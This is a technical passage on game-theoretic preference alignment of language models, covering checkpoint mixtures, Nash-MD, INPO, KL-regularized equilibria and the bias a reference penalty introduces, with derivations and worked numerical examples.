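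The main difficulties with using a mixture of past models are storing and serving them. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three checkpoints need 42 gigabytes and 10,000 need 140 terabytes. A model must also be loaded in a processor's memory to answer without delay. Spreading requests over many models leaves some processors idle and makes requests harder to batch efficiently. But a large service already runs many copies of its model, so it could replace each copy with a different checkpoint and route each request at random. This would add almost no cost as long as the mixture has no more checkpoints than the service has copies.

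The mixture may not need every checkpoint. In the 24-step run, the average of the policies at steps 0, 6, 12 and 18 is (0.310, 0.364, 0.326). Its gap is about 0.04, the same as for the average of all 24 policies, because four evenly spaced points cover the loop. This works only if the policy moves smoothly. For an arbitrary run, the standard bound on how many randomly chosen checkpoints are enough grows with log n, as does the bound on the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee that fewer checkpoints are enough.

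Adapters cut storage much further. A low-rank adapter is a set of small matrices that training adds to a model's weights while the original weights stay fixed. For a model with Mistral-7B's architecture, rank-16 adapters on the attention layers hold about 14 million numbers, or 27 megabytes. A hundred snapshots would take less than 3 gigabytes, plus one copy of the base model. Serving software can also handle requests for different adapters in one batch. But the run can then include only policies that such a small change to the base model can produce.

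Distillation produces a single model by sampling responses from the mixture and training a new network to predict them, which needs no further preference judgements. Swamy and colleagues similarly assume that a single policy can represent the mixture. In their theory, the set of available policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of policies in the set is also in the set. Tables of probabilities have this property, but networks of a fixed size generally do not, so distillation is only approximate.

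By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence from the mixture to the new network is δ nats per response, the network's gap exceeds the mixture's by at most √(2δ). Guaranteeing an increase of at most 0.1 this way requires δ to be at most 0.005 nats for an entire response, which is very hard to achieve for long texts. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual increase may be much smaller.

So the objection to the mixture is practical. It is weak with three checkpoints, as in SPPO, but becomes serious at the thousands of steps the theorems require, unless adapters, a few well-chosen checkpoints or distillation reduce the number of models.

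### Averaging weights is a different operation

One can instead average the checkpoints' weights and deploy the resulting network. Serving it takes no more compute or memory than serving one checkpoint, but its policy is not the average of the checkpoints' policies.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and chooses between responses A and B, producing A with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). At θ = 0 it produces A half the time, and at θ = 10 it produces A 99.995% of the time. An equal mixture of these two policies produces A about 75% of the time, but a model with the average weight, θ = 5, produces A 99.3% of the time.

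For a tabular policy, averaging the weights is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. If one policy almost never produces a response, the geometric mean keeps that response rare, even when the other policies produce it often. The relation is looser in a deep network because many layers lie between the weights and the probabilities.

The two averages nearly agree when the policies are close together, differing by 0.0005 at θ = 1 and θ = 1.2. On the 24-step run, the rescaled geometric mean of the same four policies has a gap of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for their true average. Averaging weights is therefore a reasonable approximation over a short stretch of training, but it becomes unreliable when the policies differ sharply.

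Nash-EMA, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, trains the learner against a second network whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the learner's. After each update, the opponent's weights become c times their old value plus (1 − c) times the learner's weights, with c slightly below 1. At c = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. Training has to store only these two networks, however long the run.

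Nash-EMA approximates fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, each player gives the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, although the best responses themselves can keep switching forever. Nash-EMA averages model weights instead of policies, emphasizes recent models over old ones, and takes small gradient steps instead of best responses. Robinson's theorem does not cover these changes, and the convergence proof in the paper by Munos and colleagues that introduced Nash-EMA is for a different algorithm, Nash-MD.

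Training against a moving average of past models does not by itself stop the learner from circling the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium of the three-response cycle, plain self-play moves the learner along a loop. The moving average trails behind the learner on that loop, so the learner's best direction against it points partly outward. In the linearized flow, if the average has a memory of one unit of time, or ten steps at η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about four and a half per lap. In Nash-EMA, the inward pull has to come from the KL penalty toward the reference policy μ.

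Training with plain self-play and using a moving average only for deployment helps partly. If the policy stays on a small loop and the average has a memory of one lap, the average also circles, at about a sixth of the policy's distance from the center.

### Solving the game separately for each prompt

The method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) needs no converged model because it leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, it samples N responses from the reference policy μ and uses a preference model to compare every pair. It then finds an equilibrium of the game defined by the resulting small preference matrix and draws the final answer from that equilibrium.

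Hosseini and colleagues give two ways to find the equilibrium. Best-of-Nash solves a linear program, which gives the equilibrium directly, without averaging policies. Nash Mirror Descent runs an optimistic variant of mirror descent on the N responses and returns the average of its policies. Because each policy is tabular, a list of N probabilities, the average is easy to compute and the average-iterate guarantee is fully usable. With N = 64 and an error term of 0.1 (explained below), the step count in their theorem is 89, so the method averages 89 lists of 64 numbers.

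This method moves the computation to inference. With N = 64, each answer takes 64 generated responses and 2,016 comparisons, while a mixture draws one stored checkpoint and generates a single response. Anyone who rejects the mixture because it takes too much compute at inference should have a stronger objection to this method. Its advantage is that it doesn't need the model's weights, so it works with models available only through a company's interface.

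The theorem bounds the gap under people's true preferences by 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from μ, and C measures how well μ covers the possible responses. C equals 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. The theorem also requires N to be at least 4C log(2/ε). With only 1,000 equally likely responses, guaranteeing a gap of 0.3 for Best-of-Nash would require an error of at most 0.0001 and almost 40,000 samples. For real text, C is astronomically large, so the bound is too large to be useful. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better than order εC in the worst case, so a useful bound would need extra assumptions, such as that the responses that matter are not rare.

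Their experiments show sizeable gains anyway. On 100 prompts from each of three datasets, a language model judged the answers against reference answers.

| Dataset | Original model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

With 100 prompts, the small differences between the two methods are within the noise. On TLDR, both match a version of the model that its developers fine-tuned with DPO. The results are win rates against fixed reference answers, so they do not measure how close either method comes to an equilibrium. The method also cannot return an answer that the original model never samples. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning is still necessary where good answers are very rare.

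## How a KL penalty toward a reference policy stops the cycling

In plain self-play, the game pushes the policy around the equilibrium but never toward it. The usual remedy is to penalize each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy μ. Developers already did this in RLHF for other reasons. Munos and colleagues note that a preference model may be more accurate on responses that resemble its training data, and that a developer may want the new model to stay close to one that has proved safe. The penalty also makes the last policy converge, although to the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

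### The regularized game

Fix μ and a regularization strength τ above zero. When π meets π', the first player now receives

(win rate of π against π') − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ).

Each player pays τ times its own divergence from μ, and the opponent collects the payment, so the two payoffs still sum to 1.

The best reply to a fixed opponent maximizes Σ π(y) w(y) − τ KL(π‖μ), because the opponent's penalty does not depend on π. This is the mirror descent problem again, with μ in place of the current policy and 1/τ in place of the step size, so the best reply is proportional to μ(y) exp(w(y)/τ). At an equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself. Writing π*_τ for this regularized equilibrium, and w*(y) for the win rate of y against it,

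π*_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(w*(y)/τ).

In RLHF with the same penalty, the optimal policy is μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), rescaled to sum to 1, and the score r is known in advance. In a preference game, the win rates depend on the policy, so we have to solve the line above for the policy. Zhou and colleagues call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for players who choose better options more often without always choosing the best.

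Under this equation, if one response wins ten percentage points more often than another, its odds relative to the other are e^(0.1/τ) times what they are under μ. That factor is about 2.7 at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.01. A response that μ never produces still has zero probability, whatever its win rate.

On the three-response cycle, take μ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and τ = 0.1. The regularized equilibrium is about (0.350, 0.284, 0.366). Responses 1, 2 and 3 win 45.9%, 50.8% and 53.3% of the time against it, and multiplying μ by the exponentials of ten times these win rates, then normalizing, gives the same policy. Response 3 is the most likely, although μ favours response 1, because response 3 beats response 1. The true equilibrium gives each response one third, and the regularized equilibrium gets closer to it as τ shrinks.

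The regularized game always has exactly one equilibrium. One exists because each player's payoff is concave in its own policy and convex in the opponent's, which is what an extension of the minimax theorem requires. That there is only one follows from an identity that the whole subject leans on. For any two policies p and q,

Σ (p(y) − q(y)) P(y≻y') (p(y') − q(y')) = 0, summed over all y and y'.

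Multiplying out gives the win rates of p against itself and q against itself, each 1/2, minus the win rates of p against q and q against p, which sum to 1, so the total is 0.

Now suppose p and q both solve the equilibrium equation:

1. Take logarithms of the two equations and subtract. This gives log(p(y)/q(y)) = (w_p(y) − w_q(y))/τ + constant, where w_p and w_q are the win rates against p and q.
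2. Multiply by p(y) − q(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p).
3. On the right, the constant drops out because the differences sum to zero. What remains is the identity divided by τ, which is zero.

Both divergences are therefore zero, so p = q. Two players with different policies cannot form an equilibrium either, since in a symmetric constant-sum game each policy in an equilibrium pair is also in equilibrium with itself. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness by a more general method that handles both players at once. The penalty thus leaves one equilibrium even when ties give the original game many. For example, if people are indifferent between all responses, the only equilibrium of the regularized game is μ.

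### Why the distance to equilibrium now shrinks

Mirror descent on the regularized game replaces the win rate with the slope of the new payoff, w_t(y) − τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)). In logarithms the update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η w_t(y) + constant,

where the constant rescales the probabilities. Every step now pulls the log-probabilities a fraction ητ of the way back to those of μ before adding the win rates. For infinitely small steps,

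d/dt log π(y) = w(y) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + constant.

At the regularized equilibrium the right side is zero for every response. Subtracting that equation gives

d/dt log π(y) = (w(y) − w*(y)) − τ log(π(y)/π*_τ(y)) + constant.

The KL divergence from π*_τ to the current policy changes at the rate −Σ π*_τ(y) d/dt log π(y). Because probabilities always sum to 1, Σ π(y) d/dt log π(y) is zero, and adding it changes nothing. The rate is therefore Σ (π(y) − π*_τ(y)) d/dt log π(y), which has two parts. The win-rate part is Σ (π(y) − π*_τ(y)) (w(y) − w*(y)), which is the identity again, so it vanishes. The penalty part is all that remains:

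d/dt KL(π*_τ‖π) = −τ (KL(π*_τ‖π) + KL(π‖π*_τ)) ≤ −τ KL(π*_τ‖π).

So the divergence decays at least as fast as exp(−τt) from any starting policy that gives positive probability to every response in the support of μ. Close to the equilibrium, the two divergences are nearly equal and the rate is about 2τ. The game still moves the policy around the equilibrium, but this motion neither increases nor decreases the divergence. On the cycle with a uniform μ, the divergence falls by about 99% in one lap at τ = 0.1 but only 35% at τ = 0.01.

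Finite step sizes bring back the outward drift. Near the equilibrium of the cycle, each step increases the current KL divergence by a fraction of about η²/12, and the penalty reduces it by a fraction of about 2ητ. The penalty outweighs the drift only if τ is larger than about η/24, or roughly 0.04 at η = 1. With a weaker penalty, the policy keeps circling at some distance from the equilibrium.

The largest allowed step, η = 1/τ, replaces the current policy with the regularized best reply to it. Repeating this step amounts to trying to solve the equilibrium equation by substituting each new guess back into it. Near the equilibrium of the cyclic game, each step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 0.29/τ, so at τ = 0.1 the distance nearly triples every time.

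### Nash-MD

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced, Nash-MD, does three things at each step:

1. It forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, π^μ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. It computes the win rate of every response against this mixture.
3. It takes a mirror descent step from the mixture, so that π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π^μ_t(y) multiplied by the exponential of η times that win rate.

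Suppose the cycle example starts again from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with η = 1, τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ. Mixing the policy with μ gives about (0.483, 0.259, 0.259), which lowers the KL divergence from the equilibrium from 0.0566 to 0.0457. The mirror step then gives (0.481, 0.231, 0.288) and raises the divergence to 0.0489. The mixing lowers the divergence by more than the mirror step raises it, so the full update brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. After 24 steps the divergence is about 0.0024, compared with 0.26 without the penalty.

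Ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game also starts each step from this mixture, as the update in logarithms shows. But it measures win rates against the current policy π_t, whereas Nash-MD uses the mixture as the opponent.

That change makes the convergence proof short. Mixing the logarithms of two policies gives

KL(π*_τ‖π^μ_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ‖π_t) + ητ (KL(π*_τ‖μ) − KL(π^μ_t‖μ)),

and a standard bound on one mirror descent step gives

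KL(π*_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_τ‖π^μ_t) + η (1/2 − win rate of π*_τ against π^μ_t) + 2η².

Add the two inequalities. The win rate and the two penalties combine into η times the difference between 1/2 and the payoff of π*_τ against the mixture in the regularized game. An equilibrium policy never receives less than 1/2, so this term is at most zero, and what remains is the theorem's main inequality:

KL(π*_τ‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ‖π_t) + 2η².

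With a constant step size, the initial divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ at each step, and the accumulated 2η² terms add an error of at most 2η/τ. To guarantee a KL divergence of 0.1 at τ = 0.1, one could set η = 0.0025, which makes the added error at most 0.05, and run until the contribution from the initial divergence has also fallen to 0.05. If the run starts at μ, the initial divergence is at most 1/(2τ) = 5 nats, because π*_τ has a regularized payoff of at least 1/2 against μ and a win rate of at most 1. The run then takes about 18,000 steps.

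The other option is to shrink the steps. With η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), counting from t = 0, the theorem gives

KL(π*_τ‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The starting policy does not appear in the bound, because the first step has ητ = 1 and discards it. By this bound, reaching a KL divergence of 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01. Each step updates the whole policy exactly.

The step counts are pessimistic because Hoeffding's lemma, which we used to bound the regret of plain self-play, also applies to the mirror step and replaces 2η² with η²/8. The final bound drops to 0.5/(τ²(T+1)), so about 500 steps are enough at τ = 0.1 and 50,000 at τ = 0.01. The bound still scales with 1/τ², so halving τ quadruples the number of steps needed.

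At a constant step size, Nash-MD also usually settles at the wrong point, a flaw that ordinary mirror descent lacks. It stops moving where π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(win rate of y against the mixture / τ), which is not the regularized equilibrium unless the differences between responses' win rates happen to be the same against the mixture as against the policy. On the cycle with μ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), τ = 0.1 and η = 1, it settles at about (0.338, 0.281, 0.381) instead of (0.350, 0.284, 0.366). The KL divergence between these two policies is about 0.0005, far below the guaranteed bound of 2η/τ, which is 20 nats here. In simulations with exact tabular updates, Zhou and colleagues saw Nash-MD converge quickly at first and then level off above zero, as a misplaced resting point would produce.

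### INPO and the opponent one can sample from

For a language model, computing the geometric mixture exactly would require normalizing over all possible texts, so the neural version of Nash-MD samples from an approximation. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game, where the opponent is the current policy and needs no approximation.

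INPO also avoids estimating win rates. It samples two responses from the current policy, asks a judge which is better, and trains the network by least squares to raise the winner's log-probability by η/2 more than the loser's, relative to the geometric mixture. Each target depends on a single verdict, but the network is fit to all pairs at once, and each response meets many opponents drawn from the current policy. The best-fitting change in a response's log-probability is therefore η times its average win rate against those opponents, up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes this loss is exactly the next mirror descent policy.

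INPO's authors prove two convergence results, which matters because descriptions of the method disagree. The comparison table in Zhou and colleagues credits INPO with last-iterate convergence and mirror descent with average-iterate convergence only, yet the same paper treats INPO as a minor modification of mirror descent. According to INPO's own theorems, the duality gap of the averaged policy in the regularized game is of order 1/√T, and the last policy satisfies

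KL(π*_τ‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T+1))

when the steps shrink on the same schedule as in Nash-MD. So INPO does have a last-iterate guarantee. Since its exact step is mirror descent on the regularized game, that algorithm has one too, and the table undersells it.

The difficulty is the constant C, which is the larger of Bτ and 1, where B is an assumed bound on |log(π_t(y)/μ(y))| for every response y and step t. Nash-MD needs no such assumption because its mirror step uses only win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, while the step in INPO also contains τ log(π_t(y)/μ(y)), which could in principle be very large. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified the assumption and that doing so is not straightforward.

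For exact updates that start at μ, though, it takes only a few lines. Let s_t be the spread of the log-ratios at step t, meaning the largest log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) minus the smallest. One update multiplies the log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds η times the win rates, which differ from one another by at most 1. Therefore

s_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) s_t + η.

The spread s_t starts at zero, and if s_t is at most 1/τ then so is s_{t+1}, so the spread never exceeds 1/τ. Because both probability distributions sum to 1, at least one log-ratio is at or below zero and at least one is at or above it, so no log-ratio can exceed the spread in absolute value. Hence B = 1/τ and C = 1. The assumption holds automatically for a tabular policy, and INPO's guarantee is only four times weaker than Nash-MD's.

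| | Bound on the KL divergence after T steps | Steps to reach 0.1 at τ = 0.1 | Steps to reach 0.1 at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, as published | 8/(τ²(T+1)) | 8,000 | 800,000 |
| INPO, as published, with C = 1 | 32/(τ²(T+1)) | 32,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Nash-MD, with Hoeffding's lemma | 0.5/(τ²(T+1)) | 500 | 50,000 |
| INPO, with Hoeffding's lemma | 2/(τ²(T+1)) | 2,000 | 200,000 |

These are upper bounds, so the order of the rows does not show which algorithm is faster. Magnetic mirror descent is closely related to this update but uses the exact KL penalty instead of only its slope, and it has been proved to converge linearly.

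The bound on the log-ratios does not hold automatically for a neural network. Training on sampled pairs determines the log-ratios of the sampled responses, but those of all other responses depend on how the shared parameters change, and nothing in the loss keeps them within 1/τ.

The published settings are far from what the theory requires. Zhang and colleagues run three iterations with a step size of 200 and τ = 1/600, in the notation used here. With these values, the last-iterate theorem guarantees a KL divergence of 0.1 only after more than 100 million steps. On the cycle with a uniform μ, exact updates could converge only with a step size below about 0.04. As with SPPO, the short training passes at a small learning rate must determine how far the model moves.

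Their ablation still gives some evidence on the penalty itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using INPO with and without the KL term. With a preference model as the judge, the term raised the win rate from 41.6% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 36.5% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard. With a reward model as the judge, the gains on the same benchmarks were 2.2 and 1.1 points. The gains are consistent but small. Three iterations leave little room for cycling, so the gains more likely reflect the penalty's older purpose of keeping the model near responses that the judge can assess.

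Later methods build on INPO, but its guarantee does not always carry over. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same regularized game to image generators but replaces the least-squares loss with a logistic one. This loss moves the preferred image's likelihood in the right direction, but not by the same amount as the exact update, so INPO's theorems do not directly cover it. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends INPO to more than two players and claims convergence to a Nash equilibrium because the average regret shrinks like 1/√T. The proof it cites, by Freund and Schapire, is for two-player constant-sum games. With three or more players, vanishing regret in general guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated, and only for the average of play, not the last policy.

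### Conversations with several turns

When a chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking the user a question may be better, but a judge who sees only that reply can misjudge it because the benefit shows only after the user responds. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore define the game over whole conversations. Two policies each hold a conversation that starts from the same prompt, and people compare the results. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference policy's distributions over conversations, which equals the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. With this penalty, the game again has a unique equilibrium.

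Shani and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), runs mirror descent separately at every point a conversation can reach. It scores a reply by the expected win rate of the finished conversation, minus the penalties the policy will incur along the way, rather than by the reply's own win rate. The opponent's conversation always starts from the beginning, even when the reply being evaluated comes late, because the aim is to beat any other policy, not only those that reach the same point. A variant plays against the geometric mixture, as Nash-MD does. Shani and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium for tabular policies.

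The weak point is the speed of convergence. Munos and colleagues report that MTPO's last policy converges at a rate that depends on 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest probability that μ gives to any response it can produce. If μ gives some response a probability of e^−200, this factor exceeds 10^86. Shani and colleagues point out that their framework also covers the case where each action is a single token. μ_min would then be the smallest probability of a token instead of a whole text, which is far larger, though still tiny.

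Munos and colleagues count independence from μ_min as an advantage of Nash-MD. For a single choice among responses, MTPO and INPO use the same update as Nash-MD, so the advantage comes from the proof rather than the algorithm. The bound on the spread of the log-ratios gives this update a guarantee that does not depend on μ_min. With several turns, the argument does not carry over unchanged, because the value of a reply includes the penalties at later turns, which can differ between replies by more than win rates can.

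## How far the regularized equilibrium lies from the true one

The KL penalty makes the final policy converge to the equilibrium π*_τ of the penalized game rather than that of the original one. People compare responses without any penalty, so π*_τ should be judged by how well it performs in the original game.

### What the penalty can cost

In the regularized game, an equilibrium policy receives at least 1/2 against every opponent π'. Written out, this means

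(win rate of π*_τ against π') − τ KL(π*_τ‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖μ) ≥ 1/2.

The term τ KL(π*_τ‖μ) is never negative, so dropping it leaves a weaker but simpler statement:

win rate of π*_τ against π' ≥ 1/2 − τ KL(π'‖μ).

The regularized equilibrium can therefore lose badly only to policies far from the reference. Suppose an opponent samples 64 responses from μ and picks one by any rule, as the inference-time method of Hosseini and colleagues does. It produces no response more than 64 times as often as μ does, so its KL divergence from μ is at most log 64, about 4.2 nats. At τ = 0.01, the regularized equilibrium wins at least 45.8% of the time against it. But an opponent that always gives the same response, which has probability e^−200 under μ, is 200 nats from μ, and at the same τ the bound gives no guarantee.

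Zhou and colleagues prove an identity that turns the bound into an equation. In the regularized game, the payoff of π*_τ against π' is exactly 1/2 + τ KL(π'‖π*_τ), so

win rate of π*_τ against π' = 1/2 + τ KL(π*_τ‖μ) − τ KL(π'‖μ) + τ KL(π'‖π*_τ).

If the opponent is the reference μ, the negative term vanishes, so the regularized equilibrium beats μ unless the two are the same. If the opponent is a true equilibrium π*, the left side is at most 1/2, so KL(π*_τ‖μ) ≤ KL(π*‖μ), meaning the regularized equilibrium is never farther from μ than a true equilibrium is. When ties give the original game several equilibria, the regularized equilibrium approaches the one closest to μ as τ shrinks to zero.

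Finally, let the opponent always give a single response y. Its divergence from any policy is the log of 1 over the probability that the policy gives y, and the equation becomes a formula for the duality gap in the original game:

Gap(π*_τ) = 2τ × (highest log(π*_τ(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π*_τ‖μ)).

Since no probability exceeds 1, the gap is at most 2τ log(1/μ(y)), where y is the best reply to π*_τ. Halving τ halves this bound, but the bound is large when μ(y) is very small.

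### Two small games

Suppose there are only two responses, response 1 beats response 2 with probability 0.6, and μ = (0.1, 0.9). The true equilibrium always gives response 1. Against any policy, response 1 wins exactly ten percentage points more often than response 2, so the equilibrium equation for the regularized game gives

log(π(1)/π(2)) = log(1/9) + 0.1/τ.

At τ = 0.1 the right side is −2.2 + 1 = −1.2, so the better response gets only 23% of the probability. The gap is 0.15, compared with 0.18 for μ. At τ = 0.01 the right side is 7.8, so the better response gets over 99.9%. The two responses are equally likely at τ ≈ 0.046.

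The penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability, so τ must be smaller when the better response is rarer under μ. If μ gave response 1 a probability of e^−200 instead of 0.1, response 1 would become more likely than response 2 only for τ below 0.0005.

In the three-response cycle, the bias can change the mixture without favouring any one response outright. Solving the equilibrium equation for the reference gives μ(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−w(y)/τ). Against the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), responses 1, 2 and 3 win 50%, 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, so at τ = 0.25 the formula gives μ ≈ (0.47, 0.39, 0.14). With that reference, training converges to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) instead of the true equilibrium of equal thirds, and the gap is 0.25. The basic bound is much looser here, since it allows an opponent that always gives response 3 to win almost 99% of the time, compared with the actual 62.5%.

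The same formula works at any τ for any policy that gives every response some probability, so every such policy is the regularized equilibrium for some reference. A smaller τ requires a more extreme reference. For (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to be the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.01, μ would have to give response 2 almost all the probability and response 3 about 10^−11. This would be a strange reference for a game with three responses, but a language model gives most individual texts far smaller probabilities.

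The bias can also be zero. With a uniform μ on the cycle, the regularized equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every τ. More generally, if μ is an equilibrium of the original game, it is also the regularized equilibrium, which is why moving the reference during training can remove the bias.

### A uniform reference over texts

Zhou and colleagues bound the gap of any policy, not only of the regularized equilibrium, when μ is uniform over n responses. No policy's KL divergence from a uniform μ exceeds log n, so the two penalties together change any payoff by at most τ log n. The duality gap is a difference between two payoffs, each of which can shift by that amount. Hence

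Gap(π) ≤ Gap_τ(π) + 2τ log n,

where Gap_τ is the same quantity in the regularized game. To reach a gap of ε in the original game, they set τ = ε/(4 log n), which uses half of ε for the bias and leaves the other half for incomplete training.

For responses of 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000, log n = 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082 nats. A gap of ε = 0.1 then requires τ ≈ 0.00002. Even if training were perfect and the bias could take up all of ε, the bound would still require τ below 0.00005.

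A simple game comes very close to the bound, so the log n is not just an artifact of the proof. Suppose one of these texts is a sensible answer that beats all the others with certainty, and the rest are gibberish that tie with one another. Against every policy, the sensible answer wins 50 percentage points more often than any gibberish text, so the regularized equilibrium makes it exp(0.5/τ) times as likely as each one. But there are e^1082 gibberish texts. At τ = 0.0005, the sensible answer's odds against all of them together are about e^(1000 − 1082) = e^−82, so the regularized equilibrium almost always gives gibberish and its gap is essentially 1.

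A trained language model is a much better reference because it already avoids gibberish. The bound on the gap then depends on the share of μ's responses that are about as good as the best reply. If that share is 1%, an opponent that samples only from those responses has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from μ, so the gap is at most about 9.2τ, and τ ≈ 0.01 keeps it below about 0.1. If the share is e^−200, the same bound requires τ ≈ 0.00025.

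A small τ also slows training. Considering this slowdown together with the regularization error answers whether Nash-MD converges to the original equilibrium, which Zhou and colleagues describe as unclear. Their conversion to a duality gap uses the KL divergence in both directions, while the Nash-MD theorem bounds it in only one. One direction is enough to bound the gap in the original game. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap of the last policy π_T exceeds that of π*_τ by at most √(2 KL(π*_τ‖π_T)). With a uniform reference and τ = ε/(4 log n), a KL divergence of at most ε²/8 therefore gives a gap of at most ε.

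By the version of the Nash-MD bound that uses Hoeffding's lemma, this takes about 64 (log n)²/ε⁴ steps. For the 100-token responses and ε = 0.1, that is about 750 billion exact updates. Zhou and colleagues' method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε at a fixed step size, up to logarithmic factors, but their proof requires the step size to shrink as n grows.

When the estimated win rates are noisy, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the final KL divergence also contains a term proportional to 1/τ. Halving τ halves the bound on the bias but doubles this term, so a developer with a fixed number of comparisons cannot simply make τ as small as possible.

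### Is the pull toward the reference a fault?

Wang and colleagues treat the bias as a defect, arguing that methods that settle at the regularized equilibrium end up "failing to accurately reflect true human preferences". In their small example game, a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but leaves the policy farther from the original equilibrium. Their remedy is to keep the penalty and periodically move the reference. The two small games above confirm that the bias can be large, since a moderate τ can leave most of the probability on the worse of two responses.

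Munos and colleagues want regularization to pull the policy toward μ, partly because they doubt the preference model's accuracy far from its training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model would be right for every pair of responses, whichever policy produced the training data. With finite data, its accuracy on a pair depends on how much training data lies nearby. If μ produced the training pairs, a policy that moves far from μ can therefore be optimized toward the model's errors.

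Suppose that μ gives response B a probability of 0.001 and response A the rest. People prefer A 90% of the time, but the preference model has seen too few examples of B and predicts that they prefer B 90% of the time. The equilibrium of the estimated game therefore always gives B. In the equilibrium of the regularized game, the log-odds of B are log(0.001/0.999) + 0.4/τ. At τ = 0.1, B has a probability of about 5%, and the gap under people's real preferences is 0.04. At τ = 0.01, B has nearly all the probability, and the gap is 0.8.

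This is the same formula as in the first small game, where the penalty held back a response that really was better. The penalty depends only on how rare a response is under μ, so it holds back good and overrated responses alike. Choosing τ therefore amounts to guessing how often the preference model is right about responses that μ rarely produces. Wang and colleagues aim to reach the equilibrium of the estimated game exactly, but that equilibrium reflects "true human preferences" only if the estimate is accurate for the responses the final policy produces.

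The disagreement therefore depends on who judges the responses. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, there is no preference model and the algorithm queries human annotators directly, so a preference model's errors can't justify the bias. The bias is then only a drawback, unless the developer wants to stay close to a model known to be safe. That reason would hold even with a perfect preference model, because comparing two answers may not capture everything that makes a model safe to use.

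Collecting new data can reduce the conflict. Munos and colleagues note that developers can keep a preference model across rounds of training and add comparisons of the updated policy's responses. The region where the model is accurate then moves with the policy, so there is less reason to pull the policy toward the original μ. But moving the reference without new comparisons removes the protection that justified the penalty.

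### Penalties other than KL

The bias argument does not require the penalty to be KL(π‖μ). *RSPO* (Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization; Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the KL term with a general convex penalty R(π, μ). It adds λR to SPPO's squared loss, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. Nash-MD builds the KL penalty into the opponent it samples from, so another penalty cannot simply be substituted.

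Besides the reverse KL, KL(π‖μ), researchers test three alternatives: the forward KL, KL(μ‖π); the chi-square divergence, χ²(π‖μ) = Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 1; and a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL.

The basic bound carries over to other penalties, with R(π', μ) in place of the KL divergence. For an opponent that always gives response y, the reverse KL is log(1/μ(y)) and the chi-square divergence is 1/μ(y) − 1. The chi-square divergence is far larger when y is rare under μ, so at the same τ the bound allows much more bias with the chi-square penalty.

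The forward KL is infinite for such an opponent, so the basic bound fails, but the equilibrium equation gives a better result. With this penalty, a player's best reply makes w(y) + τμ(y)/π(y) equal to the same constant c for every response that μ can produce. Multiply by π(y) and sum over all responses. At equilibrium the first term sums to 1/2 and the second to τ, so c = 1/2 + τ. No response's win rate can exceed c, and hence

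Gap(regularized equilibrium with forward KL) ≤ 2τ.

This holds for any reference and any number of responses. For 100-token texts, τ = 0.05 guarantees a gap of at most 0.1, while the reverse KL with a uniform reference needed a τ about a thousand times smaller.

The drawback of the forward KL is that it does little to limit the probability of a rare response that the preference model overrates. A fair comparison needs a different τ for each penalty, so the table below uses the τ at which the better response in the first small game gets exactly half the probability. It also shows the probability of the overrated response B at the same τ.

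| Penalty | τ at which the better response gets 50% | Share of overrated response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.046 | 87% |
| Forward KL | 0.063 | 84% |
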